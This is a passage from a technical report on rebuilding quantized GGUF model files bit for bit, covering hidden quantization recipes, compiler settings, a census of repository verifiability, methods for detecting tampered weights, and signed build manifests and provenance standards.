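Liu and Tsai first used only what the page disclosed: the release, the published importance matrix and the name Q4_K_M. On the x86 machine, 260 tensors matched. The other 75 were in different formats from the publisher's. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid model in which some layers replace ordinary attention with a state-space mechanism that keeps a running summary of the text. The publisher left the tensors for that mechanism at 32 bits and stored some others at 5, 6 or 8 bits, and the standard preset does neither. When they supplied the formats from the published file, all 335 tensors matched.

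On the arm64 machine they also had to deal with contraction, which changes which scales the quantizer picks:

| Build | Tensors matching with the standard preset | Tensors matching with the publisher's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| x86, contraction on or off | 260 | 335 |
| arm64, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| arm64, default settings | 140 | 193 |

A rebuilder using a Mac and the default settings would start with 140 matching tensors. Correcting only the recipe would raise the count to 193, with 142 tensors still different, and correcting only contraction would raise it to 260. A rebuilder who tried one correction at a time, and undid it when the file still failed to match, would never discover that the file matches when both are applied.

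Rebuilding with a recipe read from the file under test is still a valid check of the weights. The recipe for this model is 335 labels from a short list of formats, while the model has about 800 million weights, and nobody can hide an altered weight in a label. But a match doesn't show that the recipe is sensible. If a publisher stored an important tensor at 2 bits, a rebuilder who copied that choice would reproduce the damage exactly.

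Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 of the publisher's quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B on x86. None matched the published files when they used only the name of the format, but all did when they used the recipe. The publisher seems to use hidden recipes routinely for this model.

### The rest of the trial

The main trial covered a Q4_K_M and a Q8_0 file from each of four Qwen repositories by the same publisher. Liu and Tsai later added Granite 4.2 3B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the procedure above. The table gives the number of matching tensors. The x86 columns are for default builds.

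| Model (number of tensors) | Format | x86, page only | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe and contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (335) | Q4_K_M | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (335) | Q8_0 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (335) | Q4_K_M | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (335) | Q8_0 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (441) | Q4_K_M | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (441) | Q8_0 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
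| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (339) | Q4_K_M | 170 | 170 | 141 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (339) | Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Granite 4.2 3B (363) | Q4_K_M | 263 | 363 | not tested |
| Granite 4.2 3B (363) | Q8_0 | 363 | 363 | not tested |

Using only the information on the download pages, Liu and Tsai could rebuild just one of the eight Qwen files, the 7B model's Q8_0 version. None of the four Q4_K_M files matched. With the recipe, seven of the eight files matched on x86, and five matched on arm64 with contraction off. Two of the three arm64 failures were due to a single tensor containing the all-zero blocks that arm64 and x86 encode differently. A default arm64 build would have matched only two of the eight files.

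The Granite result shows that hidden recipes are not limited to hybrid models like Qwen3.5. Granite 4.2 3B comes from a different company and has ordinary attention layers, and the publisher quantized it with a much newer release, b10603. Only 263 of its 363 tensors matched at first, because this time the publisher had stored the attention tensors at 5 and 6 bits. With the recipe, all 363 matched. The page for the 8B version also has no note on the Q4_K_M recipe, although it does have one for a few variants, such as Q4_K_L, that keep the embedding and output weights at 8 bits.

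A rebuilder can also infer something about the publisher's computer from a match. The Qwen3.5 Q4_K_M files are identical to the output of a build without contraction, which is what an ordinary x86 machine produces from release b9222. The publisher never disclosed this, but a rebuilder who has worked it out for one file can try it first on the publisher's other files from similar releases.

### The file that did not match

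The Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the exception on x86. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce it, even though its publisher used the standard preset, with no hidden recipe, and both the importance matrix and the release (b3772) were available.

The likely cause is the compiler option `-march=native`, which b3772 uses to tailor the quantizer to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The rebuilder would therefore need to know what kind of processor the publisher had. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, using two compilers on arm64 and one on x86, each with contraction on and off. The default x86 build matched 170 of 339 tensors, and the other five builds matched 141.

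Those counts overstate how close the attempts came. Qwen2.5-7B has 141 small tensors that llama.cpp doesn't quantize, with five in each of its 28 layers (two of normalization weights and three of biases) and one at the end of the model. So five of the six builds apparently reproduced none of the 198 quantized tensors, and the best one reproduced 29. Counts of matching tensors are useful for tracing a cause, but a rebuilder should subtract the unquantized tensors before using a count to judge progress.

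The default x86 build did best, which suggests that the publisher also used an x86 machine, but with a different processor or compiler version. This is a guess, and Liu and Tsai did not find the right combination. They also failed to reproduce the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from the same publisher and release. Without any tampering, their four builds gave three different outputs, and none matched the published file. Their conversion of that model had matched the published fp16 file, so the difference must arise during quantization.

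A rebuilder could keep renting older processors and installing older compilers. If one of these setups produced matching hashes, that would settle the question, because a wrong setup has practically no chance of doing so by accident. Even many failures would be inconclusive, since the publisher could have used a setup that nobody had tried.

The 7B model's Q8_0 file, from the same old release, matched in every build because that format involves no search for a scale. Someone who wants a checkable copy of an older model may therefore do better with Q8_0, though it takes more disk space and memory than Q4_K_M. For Granite 4.2 8B, the Q8_0 file is 9.35 GB, about 1.7 times the size of the Q4_K_M file.

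### A census of 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai chose repositories for the trial whose publisher had disclosed a lot. To find out how typical that is, they defined an independent verifiability rate:

IVR = files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit ÷ files evaluated

The sample, taken in August 2026, started with the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face that had the most downloads over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. One file from each was scored, the Q4_K_M version where there was one.

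They wrote a program that read the header of each of the 198 files and its repository's file list, then checked whether an outsider could find four things: the full-precision weights, the quantizer's version, the importance matrix and some record of the build environment. They did not try to rebuild the files. If a file had no record of an importance matrix, the program classified it as made without one, which is wrong if the publisher used one but hid it.

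| Result | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| All four inputs on record | 0 |
| Weights and importance matrix obtainable, counting weights in the declared base model's repository | 148 |
| The same, but the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file | 111 |
| Model card names the llama.cpp release | 19 |

The figure of 148 is on the high side, because the base model declared for a fine-tuned model can be the parent it was fine-tuned from. The parent has different weights, so a rebuilder can't use them.

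Publishers might have described their builds in prose, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. They used a program to look for release numbers and commit identifiers in all 198 cards, then checked each hit by hand. Of the 19 cards that named the release, 18 followed the standard templates of two publishers. Another 60 cards mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only in connection with running the model. Liu and Tsai also assigned an AI agent to each of 12 cards to try to prove that the file was verifiable after all, but none succeeded. One of those 12 cards gave some build flags, which was the closest any publisher came to recording an environment.

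The zero is partly a result of how the test works. GGUF has no standard field for the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting, so a file that used only the standard fields was bound to fail. The closest field, `general.quantization_version`, gives the version of the number format, not of the quantization program. The omission is understandable because the designers wanted a file to contain everything needed to load a model, and loading one doesn't require those build details.

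The format only partly excuses the publishers, because the specification lets anyone add custom entries and a model card can contain any text. No publisher in the sample used either to record the full environment.

Publishers can also keep such records in places the census didn't check. IBM's public repository lists the tool versions for recent Granite models, along with compiler flags that restrict the build to a basic ARM processor. An outsider might well be able to rebuild IBM's GGUF files from this, though Liu and Tsai didn't test them. Some guesswork would remain, because the flags belong to a manual build, the repository also offers an automated build on Ubuntu, and neither description mentions contraction.

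The environment also matters more for some files than for others. Of the 198 files, 154 used formats that rely on a search for scales, where a different build can be expected to change the bytes. The other 44 were Q8_0 and Q4_0 files, unquantized files and custom formats, and Liu and Tsai acknowledge that they haven't shown that the environment is necessary for these.

They don't claim that the 198 files are impossible to rebuild. A rebuilder can guess at a missing record, and matching hashes confirm the guess. By that standard, they count at least three files as rebuildable, because the census had scored the Q4_K_M files of the three Qwen3.5 models that they rebuilt in the trial. The 7B model's Q8_0 file doesn't add a fourth, because the census scored that repository's Q4_K_M file, which they failed to rebuild.

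A determined rebuilder could therefore match somewhere between 3 and roughly 148 of the 198 models, or about 1.5% to 75%. The headline figure of zero measures what publishers record, not the share of models that outsiders can check.

### One publisher and small models

The trial can't narrow the range much, because every file in it came from one publisher. Liu and Tsai describe these repositories as best cases. The seven matches among the Qwen files are also weaker evidence than seven independent successes would be. The publisher probably made the six Qwen3.5 files with the same script on the same computer, so once one of them matched, the others were likely to match too.

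For most of the other repositories, a rebuilder would have to guess the release as well as the environment. llama.cpp publishes releases very often, and the two that matter most in this trial, b9222 and b10603, are almost 1,400 build numbers apart. Many of the releases between them must contain identical quantization code, which leaves fewer distinct outputs to try, but the search could still be long.

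ubergarm's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-GGUF* offers six versions of a model about 500 times the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Unlike bartowski's pages, its page prints the full quantizer command for each version, including the format of every group of tensors, under the heading "Secret Recipe". But ubergarm doesn't offer the bf16 GGUF file for download, so a rebuilder would have to convert Alibaba's checkpoint, and the result might not match ubergarm's file. The page also doesn't name the release used for each command. Four of the six versions need ik_llama.cpp, a variant of llama.cpp with its own number formats, and Liu and Tsai tested no files from that program.

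Model size is probably less of a problem than it seems. The largest Q4_K_M file that matched has 4 billion weights, and the 7-billion one failed, but its old release is a much better explanation than its size. The 1.5-billion model from the same release failed too, and the 7-billion model's Q8_0 file matched. The quantizer also processes each small block of weights separately, and a longer file just has more blocks. Borio's from-scratch build of an 81 GB file agreed with an earlier build in every tensor, although both came from one machine.

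Larger models take more disk space to rebuild. The bf16 version of the 397-billion model takes up 738 GiB, and the largest version on offer adds another 194 GiB of output, so a rebuilder needs about a terabyte in total. Anybody with a laptop can check a model with 0.8 billion weights, but far fewer people have a terabyte to spare, so large models may end up with fewer independent rebuilders.

Some of the findings don't depend on the sample. Every GGUF file lists its tensor formats in the header, so a rebuilder can always recover that part of the recipe. A few counterexamples are enough to show that the name "Q4_K_M" on a download page doesn't determine the contents of the file. Liu and Tsai leave it to others to measure how many popular files an outsider could match, which needs a larger trial with many publishers. The 111 repositories that include their own full-precision GGUF would be a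 natural place to begin. A rebuilder could try each with a fixed set of builds, such as x86 and arm64 with contraction on and off, and report how many matched.

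## What to do when the rebuilt file does not match

When the hashes of two model files differ, the rebuilder knows only that at least one byte is different. A changed file path in the metadata gives the same result as a rewritten model. The rebuilder therefore has to locate the differences before asking what caused them, as Debian's developers do with diffoscope. It makes sense to start with the quick checks and leave compiling other versions of the quantizer until last:

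1. Separate the metadata from the tensor data. A sample script in the Python package for GGUF files prints a file's metadata and the details of its tensors, so the rebuilder can compare the two headers line by line. A different path for the importance matrix is harmless. A different chat template is not, and no change to the quantizer's settings will explain it.
2. Hash each tensor. If they all match and have the same formats and dimensions, the weights are identical and only the metadata needs explaining.
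3. Compare the formats of the tensors that differ. If one file uses 4 bits for a tensor and the other uses 5, the recipes are different, and the rebuilder should copy the published formats and try again.
4. Check the importance matrix. A wrong matrix and a different build both change the scales, so their effects look alike, but the matrix is much easier to rule out. Of the 198 files in Liu and Tsai's census, 62 had details of the matrix in their headers.
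5. Find out which bytes differ within a tensor. In a Q4_K superblock, the first 16 bytes hold the scales and minimums and the rest hold the weight codes. Differences that are proportionally more common in the first 16 bytes point to build settings, as they did between Liu and Tsai's two machines.
6. Look for blocks that contain only zeros, which arm64 and x86 builds can store differently. If decoding both tensors gives the same weights throughout, the difference has no effect on the model.
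7. Rebuild with other plausible compilers, settings and processors.

The fifth step gives a clue, not a verdict, since a dishonest converter can alter scales as well as codes.

### Hashing tensors with gguf-hash

mofosyne (2024), in *gguf-hash*, added a tool for the second step to llama.cpp. Ordinary hash programs read the whole file, so they can't confirm that the weights are unchanged after somebody has edited the metadata. The manual, llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash*, recommends hashing all the tensor data together first, then using the separate hash of each tensor to find the ones that differ. The tool can also save these hashes as a list and check another file against it.

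The source code of *gguf-hash*, as first released, shows several ways to misread the result:

- The default hash, xxh64, is a fast one meant for developers' automated tests. It isn't designed to resist somebody who deliberately constructs two inputs with the same hash. A rebuilder looking for tampering should choose SHA-256 with the option `--sha256`.
- The tool hashes only the raw bytes of a tensor, without its format or dimensions. fp16 and bf16 both use two bytes per weight, so changing the label from one to the other leaves the hash as it was. But the two bytes that mean 1 in fp16 mean about 0.008 in bf16, so the model would be ruined. This is why the rebuilder has to compare the headers too.
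- It looks up each tensor by file name as well as tensor name. If the rebuilt file has a different name from the published one, the tool finds no entries to compare.
- A tensor that is missing from the list doesn't count as a failure. If the list also lacks the hash for the whole model, a file with an extra tensor can pass.

### Trying other builds

For a recent release of llama.cpp, an ordinary x86 build and a default arm64 build may be the only two worth trying. Older releases tailor the quantizer to the processor, so their output may differ with each processor generation.

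This tailoring also caused trouble for people who package llama.cpp itself. While working on reproducible builds for the Linux distribution openSUSE, bmwiedemann (2025) reported in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* that different machines produced different copies of the program, which made results difficult to verify. The maintainers accepted a change that avoids the tailoring when the packager asks for a reproducible build. If a publisher quantizes with such a package, rebuilders can install the same program without having to guess which processor it was tailored to.

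The published file needs to match only one of the candidate builds. Each candidate is an unaltered quantization of the checkpoint, so trying more of them doesn't make it easier for an altered file to pass. Liu and Tsai accept this approach when the plausible environments are few and known. Without a record of the environment, however, a rebuilder can't tell whether the list of candidates is complete.

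### When nothing matches

Liu and Tsai never reproduced the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they don't accuse anyone, because the file was made with an old software release, which could innocently explain the mismatch. However, a dishonest converter could give the same explanation, and could even choose an old release for that reason.

An unexplained mismatch does not prove tampering, but it should not be ignored. The fairest report is "not reproduced", with a list of the builds tried and the tensors that still differ, so that the next rebuilder can continue from there. The publisher may be able to resolve the mismatch by naming the processor and compiler used.

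A rebuilder who only wants a safe copy can simply run the rebuilt file, which is a faithful quantization of the checkpoint if the tool is sound. People who lack the time or disk space to make their own still need to know whether to trust the published file.

### How large are honest differences?

If differences between honest builds could always be told apart from tampering, a rebuilder could clear a file without finding the exact build. Liu and Tsai tested this by turning the quantized codes back into weights and measuring how much each weight differed between two files. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor, so that they could compare tensors whose weights vary in scale.

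There is some reason to expect a clear difference in size between the changes caused by rebuilding and those caused by someone editing the codes. Suppose a weight has the code 3 and the scale 0.1, so it decodes to 0.30. If another build uses the scale 0.1001, the weight becomes 0.3003. If someone changes the code to 4, the weight becomes 0.40, a change more than 300 times as large. Codes are whole numbers, so a code can't change by less than 1.

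For the honest case, Liu and Tsai compared two arm64 builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one with contraction and one without. They simulated tampering by moving randomly chosen codes by one step.

| Format | Weights that differed between honest builds | Median honest change (standard deviations) | Median one-step edit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 0.22% | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| Q5_K_M | 0.056% | 0.0017 | 0.13 |

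A typical edit to the Q4_K_M file was about 20 times as large as a typical honest change, but the two groups overlap a little. Of the Q4_K_M weights that honest builds changed, about 1% moved by 0.26 standard deviations or more, which is nearly a full step, because a new scale can push a weight to the next code. A rebuilder therefore can't conclude that a file was edited just because one weight moved a full step, and has to count how many did.

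### The detection floor

Liu and Tsai measured the share of weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. To imitate a dishonest converter using a different computer, they took an honest rebuild from one environment, added one-step edits at random places, and compared the result with a reference file from another environment. They looked for the detection floor, the smallest share of edited weights they could reliably distinguish from honest variation.

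With the two arm64 builds, the floor was 0.02% of the weights for Q4_K, the main format in a Q4_K_M file, and 0.005% for Q5_K. It was higher for Q6_K, at 0.05%, because most single steps in Q6_K are too small to cross the 0.1 threshold.

The floor rises when the honest builds have less in common. Between the two arm64 builds, 0.018% of the Q4_K weights crossed the threshold. Between an x86 build tailored to its processor and the reference, it was 0.13% to 0.19%, and edits have to stand out against that. The 1.5-billion model has about 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K, so even a small percentage leaves room for many edits:

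| What the rebuilder knows about the publisher's build | Smallest detectable share of edits | Approximate number of edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| It differs from the reference only in contraction | 0.02% | 200,000 |
| It is a tailored x86 build | 0.1% | 1.1 million |
| It could be any of the environments tested | 0.2% | 2 million |

In the last case, Liu and Tsai flagged a model if more than 0.19% of its weights crossed the threshold. That was the highest value in their five comparisons between honest builds, so the rule couldn't falsely flag any of them. The only file they tested outside the calibration was the published Q4_K_M version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had failed to reproduce. It passed, with 0.13% of its weights crossing the threshold. This is mildly reassuring about that file, but a single file is a weak test of the rule, and a rebuilder with a different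 model or processor would have to recalibrate it.

The count can also miss a few very large edits, so Liu and Tsai added a second measure, the largest single change in the model. Honest builds reached at most 2.36 standard deviations, while moving one code as far as possible gave at least 2.40. The measure separated the two every time, but the margin is so narrow that another honest build could easily reach 2.40.

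Increasing all the scales in the Q4_K weights by 2% severely damaged the model, and the count detected the change. Neither measure detected an increase of 0.5%, though it raised perplexity by only 0.29%. More seriously, Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit could change the model's output without any of their statistics detecting it. A low score therefore can't rule out tampering, though a high one is good reason to investigate a file.

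### Tolerances or exact agreement

Some researchers prefer to accept a range of results rather than require identical ones. *TAO* (2025) does this for neural network computations. It sets an acceptable error for each operation, based on the rules of floating-point arithmetic and on measured errors. When two parties disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation. People can keep using their usual fast GPU routines without needing trusted hardware. *TAO* reports that the method held up in a study of attacks.

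*Hawkeye* (2026) objects to looser checks that assume differences between machines are small enough to ignore, because they have no formal guarantee and a malicious provider might exploit the allowed variation. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing fine-tuning done by an outside company, rejects tolerances because an attacker could accumulate small shifts in the model. It requires rerun training steps to match the originals bit for bit, and achieved this when the hardware and software environments were the same.

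Tolerances may be the practical choice where exact repetition would be slow or impossible. The case for them is much weaker for llama.cpp's quantizer, where one compiler option made the tested k-quants identical across machines with no measurable loss of quality. When untampered builds match exactly, nobody has to judge whether a difference is suspiciously large. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so comparing hashes also catches the targeted edit that the statistical checks missed.

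Exact agreement might become easier on GPUs too. *Hawkeye* reproduces Nvidia Tensor Core matrix multiplications bit for bit on a CPU, given only the type of GPU that did the original work. Someone rebuilding a GPTQ model might then not have to rent the publisher's type of GPU, although the factorization and the column-by-column corrections would also have to match.

### Rebuilding a random sample

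Checking a random sample of blocks could save work. The idea comes from cloud storage, where Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, wanted customers to be able to check that a storage company still had their files without downloading them. If 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are corrupted, checking 460 blocks at random has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one corrupted block.

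For a model, let N be the number of blocks, m the number that somebody has altered, and k the number that the rebuilder checks. The first block drawn is unaltered with probability (N − m)/N. If it is, N − m − 1 unaltered blocks remain among N − 1, so the second is also unaltered with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying all k of these fractions gives the chance of missing every altered block. The same number comes from counting samples. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k blocks from N, and C(N − m, k) of them avoid the altered ones, so the probability of detection is

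P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Each fraction in the product is at most 1 − m/N, so the chance of missing everything is at most (1 − m/N)ᵏ, which in turn is at most e^(−km/N). When the sample is a small part of the file, this gives a good approximation:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

For a 95% chance of detection, e^(−km/N) has to be 0.05, so km/N is about 3 and the rebuilder has to check about 3N/m blocks. If half as many blocks are altered, the rebuilder has to check twice as many.

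Liu and Tsai apply this to a model with 7 billion weights, which has about 27 million superblocks of 256 weights. With 100 altered superblocks, the rebuilder needs to check about 810,000. The approximation fails when there is only one altered superblock, since it would call for a sample three times the size of the file. The exact formula then reduces to P = k/N, so 95% detection means checking 95% of the file. The exact formula gives these figures:

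| Altered superblocks | Superblocks to check for 95% detection | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 81,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 810,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 7 million | 26% |
| 1 | 26 million | 95% |

Sampling therefore detects widespread changes well but often misses sparse ones, which a careful attacker would prefer. Ateniese and colleagues addressed this weakness by adding redundant data so that the customer could repair small amounts of damage. This remedy doesn't work for converted models. In cloud storage, the customer adds the redundancy before handing over the file. With a converted model, the converter would have to add it, and a dishonest converter would encode the altered model.

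Even a 3% sample saves less than it seems to. The publisher has to commit to the whole file before learning which superblocks the rebuilder will check, or they could alter it afterward. They can do this with a Merkle tree, which hashes every superblock, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one is left. To prove that a superblock belongs to the committed file, the publisher sends the hashes that connect it to that last hash. For this model, that means sending 25 hashes of 32 bytes, or 800 bytes, for a superblock that takes up only 144 bytes in Q4_K. The proofs for 810,000 superblocks total about 0.65 GB, although combining them would make them a few times smaller.

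The rebuilder also needs the original weights for each sampled block and has to verify that they are genuine. If the developer signed a single hash of the whole checkpoint, the rebuilder can do this only by downloading all 14 GB, and quantizing the entire model then takes fairly little extra work. Sampling also doesn't remove the need for exact agreement, because a sampled block can differ for the same harmless reasons as a whole file.

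Several rebuilders could divide the work instead. llama.cpp chooses the codes for each block separately, so twenty people could each rebuild a different twentieth of the tensors and together check every block. But if only one person checks each part, a dishonest member could hide an edit in theirs, so at least two people should rebuild each part.

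## What to record, sign and publish so that others can rebuild

A publisher can prevent most unexplained mismatches by recording the inputs while making the file, when they are all still at hand. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest that lists the inputs, settings and outputs with their hashes. The signer thereby claims that these inputs produce this file, and outsiders can test that claim.

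### A sample manifest

The sample below is for an imaginary Q4_K_M version of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. A real manifest would contain the hashes themselves.

| Field | Sample entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source checkpoint | IBM's repository, the exact revision and a hash of each file | The rebuilder may start from a later revision or from the base model |
| Conversion | llama.cpp b10603, bf16, hash of the full-precision GGUF | The rebuilder can't tell whether a mismatch began in the conversion or the quantization |
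| Recipe | The full command and the format of all 363 tensors | The header gives the formats, but the rebuilder has to guess options such as `--exclude-weights` |
| Importance matrix | Hash and download address, or "none" | The rebuilder has to recompute the matrix, which changes the output |
| Tokenizer and chat template | A hash for each | Someone who compares only the weights will miss an altered template |
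| Quantizer | llama.cpp b10603, with the commit | The rebuilder has to try one release after another |
| Compiler and settings | GCC 14.2, `-ffp-contract=off` | An honest rebuild may pick different scales and look like tampering |
| Processor | x86-64, basic instruction set | Blocks of zeros can differ, and older releases can differ throughout |
| Shipped file | Hash of the whole file and of each tensor | Nothing connects the manifest to the download |
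| Signer | Name or public key, and a signature over all the other fields | An attacker could replace the file and the manifest together |

The signed record needs an entry for the importance matrix even if the publisher didn't use one. llama.cpp's quantizer has an option, `--hide-imatrix`, that leaves the matrix out of the file's header, so a publisher whose file doesn't mention a matrix may still have used one. If the entry says "none", others can check it by rebuilding the file without a matrix.

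The manifest is small. The names, formats and hashes of 363 tensors take up less than 50 kB.

Liu and Tsai want llama.cpp to write its release and build settings into the GGUF file automatically, which would spare publishers the work. But if the file's header also named the processor or the exact compiler version, builds that differed in either would have different whole-file hashes even when their weights were identical. The Tor Project had a similar problem when it put a code signature inside the browser. It would be safer to limit the header to details that every rebuilder must share, such as the release and the contraction setting, and to keep the rest in a separate manifest.

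Publishers who wrap a GGUF file in another package should make that step repeatable too. *pack* (2026), a software library for this purpose, sorts the contents into a fixed order and leaves out timestamps, so the same inputs always give a package with the same hash. It also records the original file's hash.

### What existing standards require

Liu and Tsai looked at several standards for signing models and recording their origins. None of them requires the publisher to identify the importance matrix used for a quantization, or to describe the build environment well enough for someone else to recreate it.

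OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation. NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalog, and IBM signs Granite models with the same software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file in the model's folder with its hash and signs the list. It also describes an optional section for custom notes, which the software did not yet support. Four months later, the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still described signed model-card information as a plan.

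If the importance matrix is in the folder, an OMS signature covers it but doesn't connect it to the quantized file. A publisher could make that connection by adding a manifest to the folder before signing. Adding the manifest afterward could cause trouble, because IBM's *Signature verification* says users must make sure their copy has no added, missing or changed files before they check the signature.

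The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provenance format describes how a build platform made a file, and one of its stated purposes is to let others rebuild that file. The record must identify the build type, the platform and the parameters that the user chose. It also has fields for the hashes of other inputs and for settings that the platform chose. SLSA acknowledges that a rebuilder may need those settings but leaves them optional, on the grounds that users already trust the platform.

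Trusting the build platform is reasonable when a separate company operates it. It is less helpful when a volunteer quantizes models at home, because the publisher also operates the platform. SLSA 1.0 dropped the field for declaring a build reproducible and instead treats the platform's identity as implying whether it is.

The gaps remain even at SLSA Build Level 3. The record must include every parameter the user can set, but the list of input files only has to be complete on a best-effort basis. A valid record could therefore include the name of an importance matrix, because it was part of the command, but not its hash. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* describes the same division of fields in SLSA 1.2, the current version.

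OMS signatures and SLSA provenance both use in-toto, a general format for signed statements. An in-toto statement lists the files it covers, with their hashes, and gives the type of claim. Whoever defines that type decides what else the statement includes. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that inventories of a model's components can also use this format, so a publisher could attach several kinds of statement to one model.

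CycloneDX is a standard for bills of materials, and its machine-learning version, ML-BOM, covers models and datasets. A publisher can list the checkpoint and the importance matrix as components and put other details in custom properties, but the standard doesn't require either.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is the closest match to a quantization manifest. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it has no formal standing there. The first version, from March 2026, includes a signed quantization record with hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, along with hashes and rounding errors for each layer.

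The sample record gives the recipe only as "gguf-q4_k_m", which was not enough to rebuild any of the Q4_K_M files in Liu and Tsai's trial. The program's hash would let a rebuilder confirm that they have the publisher's exact copy, but they couldn't use it to build an equivalent one for another processor. Sharif also recommends rejecting files whose rounding errors are too large, but a targeted edit can stay below such a limit. Liu and Tsai report that the second version, published in August 2026, still doesn't require the importance matrix or the compiler settings.

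In the table, "optional" means the format has a suitable place for the information. The last column describes the quantization record in the draft's first version.

| Field | OMS | SLSA provenance | CycloneDX ML-BOM | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of shipped file | required | required | optional | included |
| Hash of source weights | not linked to the output | optional | optional | included |
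| Format of each tensor | no field | only as far as the command gives it | custom property | preset name only |
| Hash of importance matrix | only if it is in the folder | optional | optional | no field |
| Tokenizer and chat template | only through file hashes | optional | optional | only through the file hash |
| Tool release | no field | optional | optional | included |
| Compiler, settings, processor | no field | optional | custom property | no field |
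| Signer or builder | signature required | platform identity required | optional | included |

Publishers can record the whole sample manifest in SLSA provenance, so they don't have to wait for a new standard. The command and recipe would be user parameters; the checkpoint, matrix and llama.cpp source code would be input files; and the compiler and processor would be platform settings. But users need to know that these fields will be there. SLSA lets anyone define a build type with its own instructions and fields, and Liu and Tsai argue that quantization needs a definition that makes the missing fields mandatory.

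### ggufpacker and its limits

ggufpacker, by the developer who proposed turning off contraction in llama.cpp, already automates much of this for new GGUF files. According to Liu and Tsai, the tool fixes the inputs to a quantization and packages them as a recipe, which can cover all the quantized versions of one model. The project then repeats the quantization on different machines, using a public testing service, and publishes attestations that the outputs are identical.

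These attestations cover only files made with contraction off. The project reports that it can reproduce older Q8_0 files exactly, but most older k-quants need a "correction delta", a record of the differences between the rebuilt file and the published one. Applying the delta gives users the published bytes, but the project can't attest that those bytes were quantized honestly, because the delta would contain any changes a dishonest converter had made to the weights along with the harmless rounding differences.

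ggufpacker therefore works best when the publisher uses it from the start. It can't recover a compiler version that nobody wrote down. Rebuilds on the project's own testing service also don't replace rebuilds by outsiders, because anyone who controlled the project's account could interfere with all of its results.

### Publishing the results

Most users will never rebuild a model. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders sign a report of each match or mismatch and submit it to a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry without being noticed. A user could then look up a file's hash and see who had reproduced the file.

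Such a log usually stores its entries in a Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs the hash at the top. Proving that a report is among a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A second kind of proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in an earlier one, so anyone who kept an old top hash can detect a deletion, such as the operator removing a mismatch report at a publisher's request.

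Sigstore already has a log like this for signatures. Its documentation advises people who sign models to watch the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make. PyPI displays signed provenance records next to the files they describe, and a model hub could do the same with manifests and rebuild reports.

A useful report would contain the hash of the manifest, the hash that the rebuilder obtained, the rebuilder's own compiler and processor, and a list of any tensors that differ. Other people could then repeat the rebuild and check the report. The log can't show whether a report is true, because a rebuilder could copy the published hash and report a match without rebuilding the file. For a new release, the publisher could prevent this by sharing the inputs first and holding back the finished file until several rebuilders had committed to their results.

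Public reports would also help users follow CoSAI's advice about signers who make false claims. If several people rebuild a model from a complete manifest and confirm that the result doesn't match the published one, users have a concrete reason to stop trusting the publisher.

### Why one honest rebuilder can be enough

If the inputs in a manifest can produce only one file, a disagreement between rebuilders should be settled by repeating the rebuild rather than by counting votes. Suppose a dishonest converter publishes a different file, and nine of ten rebuilders report a match because they colluded or skipped the work. The tenth rebuilds the file honestly and gets a hash that doesn't match the published file. Anyone who doubts that result can repeat the rebuild and will get the same hash as the tenth, whatever the other nine reported.

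This reasoning assumes, as Liu and Tsai state, that nobody can find two files with the same hash and that at least one rebuilder follows the stated process faithfully. The output also has to be the same on every rebuilder's machine. Otherwise, the tenth rebuilder may get a different hash only because of a different processor.

More rebuilders make it more likely that at least one is trustworthy. If each independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest or hacked, the probability that all of them are is 10% with one rebuilder, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. The benefit will be smaller if they all download the same prebuilt quantizer or rent servers from the same company.

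Having several rebuilders also protects publishers from false alarms. A computer with faulty memory can produce a mismatch for a good file, and a malicious rebuilder can falsely report one. Users could reasonably wait for matches from two or three unrelated rebuilders before using a file, and hold off if anyone reports an unexplained mismatch.

### What one rebuild costs

For a model with 7 billion weights, the 16-bit source is about 14 GB. The *GGUF quantization guide* gives the size of a Q4_K_M version as about 3.8 GB. If the manifest contains the quantized file's hash, the rebuilder needs to download that file only if the hashes differ and somebody has to find out why.

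| Starting point | Download | Disk space |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's full-precision GGUF | 14 GB | 18 GB |
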